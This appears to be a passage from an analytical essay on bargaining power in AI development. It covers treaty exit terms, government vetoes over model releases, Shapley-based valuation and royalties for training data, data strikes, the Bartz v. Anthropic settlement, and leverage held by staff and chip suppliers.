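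In a treaty that only limits AI development, each government receives the others' restraint in return for its own. Finke examines how such a treaty should end, assuming that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

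Finke bases the notice period on the possibility that a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so that much notice would give the members time to stay ahead. Finke would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

A treaty's exit terms affect the original bargain because they help to set the disagreement point. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one country's notice could end the whole treaty within two years. This fits the gamma assumption, in which a departure breaks up the group. The Paris climate agreement is closer to delta, since the other members kept the agreement going when the United States withdrew. If a country could leave an AI treaty and still benefit from the other members' restraint, it could demand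 a lot in return for staying.

A country could realistically leave an agreement early. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit, but the United States withdrew in 2002 by invoking a clause about extraordinary events. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal. A fixed end date avoids arguments about whether a country may leave, but Finke warns that developers could spend the last months preparing to expand as soon as the limits lapse. That would strengthen their governments' fallbacks just as talks on an extension began.

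As of early December 2026, the United States and China have started talking about AI but have not announced a treaty of this kind. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, "The AI arms race has a new front", December 2026).

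The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (November 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word, so neither has given up much bargaining power.

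### A government's veto over a release

A government can also be outside a project in its own country. It may own no part of a developer and contribute nothing to its models, yet have the power to keep them off the market.

The United States used this power in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

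The second position assigns a value to such a veto. Suppose a release is worth 100 to a company, and the government loses nothing by refusing permission. The threat value gives the government 50, the same half share as the official who faced a single applicant for a licence. If the government would instead lose 40 in taxes and useful services by refusing, it could extract only 30, half the difference between the company's loss and its own.

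Under the third position, a government can demand something for not using its veto only if it would rather block the model than allow its release on the company's terms. A government would prefer to block a model it expects to do more harm than good. In June the Commerce Department showed it was willing to impose a withdrawal, so companies have reason to take its next request seriously, even if the framework is officially voluntary. The 19 days without the models do not show how much the government could have demanded, or whether it would have kept the order in place if doing so had hurt its own interests more.

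A veto may also protect people who would otherwise bear the risk of a dangerous model. If so, removing it from the game, as one might remove sabotage, would eliminate a legitimate safeguard. The harder task is to stop officials from using a power meant for safety to obtain something unrelated, such as cheaper services or political support.

Published criteria would help companies judge whether a government's demands are about safety. Under Belfield's proposal for regulating releases, independent evaluators would test a high-risk model, and regulators could require further tests or safeguards if the results did not show that it was acceptably safe. A company could then compare the demand with the evidence. According to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026), the administration was still withholding details of the American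 framework in early November, so outsiders could not check whether it was asking for safety measures or for something else.

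## People and firms that contribute to AI models: data owners, staff and suppliers

Writers, engineers and chip makers contribute to AI models, whereas a government can veto a model without contributing to it. Researchers can test what each owner of training data adds by training a model with that owner's data, training it again without that data, and comparing the results.

### Pricing data by retraining

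Data Shapley, from *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), treats each source of data as a player in a game. The worth of a coalition is the test score of a model trained only on its members' data. A source's value is its Shapley value in this game, multiplied by a constant that converts test scores into a unit such as money.

Ghorbani and Zou valued patient records from 22 British health centres by how much they helped to predict cancer. The Nottingham records had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. Older people were more likely to develop the disease across all the centres, but in the Nottingham data the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this weakened the model. A source's value depends on the learning algorithm, the test and the other data, so the same records can have a different value in another project.

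Retraining measures what happens if a data owner stays idle. So a data owner in the outsider's place in the running example would get 10, even if they could also sue the laboratory or corrupt its other data.

### What the calculation costs

An exact calculation requires a model for every combination of sources, or over a million models for 20 sources. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead averages over 64 random orders of adding the sources, which would take at most 1,280 models for the same 20 sources. It also uses smaller stand-in models, so the values may not match what the data contributed to the real model. For models trained on human preferences, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) reconstructs each combination's score from models trained on single datasets.

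*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to value training examples without retraining the model. A model learns in many small steps. At each step, the method estimates how much each training example improves the model's answers on a set of test examples, and the example's value is the sum of these estimates. With enough memory, the fastest version takes no longer than ordinary training. On GPT-2, an early language model, the fastest version generally estimated the effect of a step to within 10%, and a slower version to within 4%. These are errors in single steps, so the errors in the final payments could be larger or smaller.

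The method also removes an example from only one training step at a time, when the model has already learned from the same data in earlier steps. It therefore measures a contribution to one actual training run, and does not show what model the developer would have had if the owner had refused from the start. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer must also choose the test examples before training begins. This is awkward if nobody yet knows what customers will use the model for.

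*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that need even less computation because they use a substitute score, and one study explored asking a language model to estimate the data's value. Such methods may help a developer choose data, but an owner who disputes a payment would have no experiment to check.

Even with accurate measurement, a deliberately corrupted example still earns credit if it happens to improve the training score, as *ANML* (2026) notes. Payments also become tiny when there are many owners. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) proves that one owner's value shrinks roughly in proportion to log(n)/n as the number of owners n grows. By this formula, going from 10 owners to 1,000 reduces the main part of the value by about 97%. That part is zero for an owner whose data resembles everyone else's. The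 proof assumes that performance depends smoothly on the mix of data and not on its quantity, so it may understate the value of having more text.

### Royalties for copyright holders

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing the royalty on each picture sold among artists in proportion to their Shapley values, with negative values counted as zero. These values are calculated from the worth of each coalition of artists, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model trained on their work would produce that picture.

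In a test with paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, the largest share went to the artist whose style the generated picture most resembled. In a test with text, medical abstracts contributed most to a medical passage, while records of the European Parliament had a negative value.

The shares were less informative when nobody had contributed much. For logos in the style of Coca-Cola and DHL, whose logos were not in the data, the four brands that had supplied logos received almost equal shares. The formula divides whatever money is available, even if the owners' work barely affected the result. It also doesn't show how much money should be available, because it uses probabilities in place of the unknown revenue that each coalition could have earned.

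Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest dividing revenue between the developer and the data owners by adding the developer as a player without whom nothing gets made. The developer then gets half of the value the data adds if the owners' contributions simply add up, and more if the owners can replace each other.

### Two archives that can replace each other

Suppose a developer earns 60 with neither of two similar archives, 95 with one and 100 with both. The archives earn nothing without the developer. Each archive adds only 5 if the developer already has the other, but together they add 40.

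Under the Shapley value, each archive gets 7.5 and the developer gets 85. If the archives merge or appoint one negotiator, the calculation has only two parties, and splitting the 40 equally gives the archives 20 in total.

| How the parties set the payment | Both archives together | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Each archive bargains alone, expecting the other to sign | 5 | 95 |
| Shapley value with two separate archives | 15 | 85 |
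| The archives bargain as one | 20 | 80 |
| They bargain as one and can also corrupt other data | 30 | 70 |

In the first row, the developer and each archive negotiate over the last 5 and split it equally. The last row assumes that the archives can corrupt other data at no cost, and that doing so would reduce what the developer earns without the archives from 60 to 40.

The owners gain by acting as one party because their archives are substitutes. If the developer needed both archives to earn anything extra, the owners would do better separately, because each could block the whole gain. Each would then get 13.3, or 26.7 in total, compared with the 20 they would still get as one party.

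An owner can also gain by pretending to be several owners. Suppose the two archives divide a royalty pool by Shapley shares after setting aside the developer's part. Each gets half, but if one archive registers a copy of its collection under a second name, its combined share rises to 62.5%, even though the copy adds nothing. Wang, Deng and colleagues recognize this weakness and leave the remedy to future work.

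### Strikes and altered data

Data owners who dislike the share the formula gives them can withhold new work, sue, or spoil the data that a developer continues to collect. Withholding work affects only future models, because finished models have already been trained.

*Data Leverage* (2020) calls the organized withholding or deletion of data a data strike, and suggests predicting its effect from research on how performance improves with more data. If a model's error falls by about 7% each time its data doubles, losing half the data would raise the error by about 7%, losing a tenth by about 1%, and losing a hundredth by about 0.1%. A strike by a few ordinary users would therefore have little effect. It could have more if the strikers were unusually active or supplied most of the data about one subject, such as a film genre.

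People can also alter their data to influence a system. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studies listeners who coordinate changes to their playlists to promote a song. When 1% of listeners took part, the action affected the chosen song by far the most and did not disproportionately harm any other artist. In an optimistic scenario where the song was already becoming popular, the action improved the service's recommendations, so such changes do not always harm the system.

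*Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that errors in carrying out a plan can weaken a group's effect, so larger groups are not necessarily stronger. Organizers may do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on a group's influence that the group can calculate even if it knows only part of what other groups plan. These limits could make a threat to change a model more believable, but they don't measure how much a company would pay to prevent the change.

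### What authors received from Anthropic

A lawsuit can have a much larger effect. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. According to the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a summary of the 2025 ruling, the judge found that training models on the books was fair use, which does not require the authors' permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use.

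The parties settled for $1.5 billion in 2025, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on July 20 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, and by April rights holders had claimed 91.3% of them.

This payment is the same for each work, however much its text might contribute to a model. Anthropic also stated that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two pirated collections. If that is true, retraining those models without the pirated copies would change nothing, so Data Shapley would value the copies at zero.

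The court judged the amount by what the authors might have won or lost at trial. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, or about $72 billion in total. At $750 per work, the most common award, the total would have been about $360 million. The authors could also have lost, or spent years on appeals.

The settlement therefore resembles a bargain whose disagreement point is a trial. For example, suppose the authors had an even chance of winning $3 billion and each side's legal costs would have been $50 million. The authors could then expect to gain $1.45 billion from a trial and Anthropic could expect to lose $1.55 billion, so splitting the $100 million in saved legal costs equally gives a settlement of $1.5 billion. These numbers are invented, and many others would give the same figure.

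The authors' books were also interchangeable, like the archives. The judge accepted that Anthropic needed large quantities of good text, but no particular book. A single author therefore had little bargaining power, but a class action let the owners of nearly half a million works negotiate together.

The payments also depended more on legal rights than on how useful a book was. Only books registered with the Copyright Office in time qualified. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who lost payments on three books because a publisher had not registered them. After legal fees and other costs, about $3,127 remained for each claimed work. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher usually split this equally. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 eligible titles, expected about $21 million.

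Some owners chose to keep the threat of their own lawsuit. The court counted 350 valid requests to leave the settlement, covering 1,802 works, and about 100 authors and publishers who left have filed their own lawsuits. Those who stayed can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce or over its future conduct, so the settlement resolves only part of the dispute. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of November 23, 2026.

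### Licences, staff and chips

The same ruling limits what an owner can charge for a licence, because the judge also found it lawful for Anthropic to buy used books and scan them. Suppose a book would add $50 to a developer's earnings, and buying and scanning a copy costs $20. The developer will pay the author at most $20 for a digital copy, and an equal split of that $20 saving gives the author $10. If the author could block every other source, an equal split of the $50 would give the author $25. Other courts may rule differently, and that risk gives developers another reason to buy licences.

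Data owners have more leverage when a developer cannot easily get their material elsewhere, as with a private database or a steady supply of new articles. OpenAI has signed licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, among others. The fee for a news licence may cover past articles, access to future ones and a lower risk of lawsuits, so it does not measure how much the past articles alone contribute to a model.

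Staff can withhold their work too. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the company's employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within days, and the board's membership changed. Investors had also pressed for his return, so it is unclear how much the letter achieved by itself.

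One engineer's resignation might have done OpenAI little harm, but losing nearly everyone could have destroyed it, so acting together mattered for the staff as it did for the authors. Many employees had a financial stake in the company that a mass departure could have made worthless. Microsoft's willingness to hire them reduced what they stood to lose by leaving, which made their threat more credible. In their letter, the staff asked for a change in who controlled the company, which would be hard to express as a share of its earnings.

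A supplier of scarce chips may need only the threat of selling to someone else. If a project earns 100 with a batch of chips and nothing without it, the Shapley value gives the supplier and the developer 50 each. If another buyer would pay 70, the supplier and developer negotiate over only the remaining 30, and an equal split raises the price to 85. If there is instead a second supplier with equally good chips and no other buyer, the Shapley value gives the developer 66.7 and each supplier 16.7.

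A supplier's contribution is therefore harder to separate from its leverage here than in a case of sabotage. Each chip does the same work in all three cases, but the supplier's marginal contribution depends on who else could provide chips.

### Should contribution alone set the payment?

Payment by contribution protects people who cannot organize or sue. An unregistered book would earn as much as an equally useful registered one. In the two-archive example, the Shapley value gives the owners 15, three times what they get if the developer bargains with each separately. Owners would also have no reason to learn how to corrupt data, as long as the test could detect the corruption.

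The main objection is that owners normally have a right to refuse. Suppose an illustrator's work would add 10 to a model's earnings, but the model would then imitate the illustrator and cost them 20 in lost commissions. If the illustrator were paid half of the 10, they would still lose 15 overall, and the two parties together would lose 10. A right to refuse would let the illustrator prevent this, unless the model could learn the same style from other sources. In *Bartz*, the judge did not count competition from AI-generated works as a harm to the authors' market.

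Data owners may also distrust a formula that the developer controls. The developer usually chooses the test, has the only copy of the model and decides whether to count a publisher as one party or as a thousand authors. Independent auditors could check the calculations, but they would still have to choose which uses of the model to measure.

The law can let data owners withhold their data without rewarding damage. If it bans corrupting data but lets the archives bargain together, their share falls from 30 to 20. Joint bargaining may itself be illegal, because competition law often prevents independent firms from agreeing on prices. Class actions and licensing societies are partial exceptions, and they matter most to owners whose works can easily replace each other.

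Past infringement needs a different rule from future licences because the penalty, like a fine for sabotage, has to allow for the chance of escaping detection. If a licence costs 10 and a developer that copies without permission has an even chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed 20 to make buying the licence cheaper on average. That is more than the data owner's contribution alone would justify.
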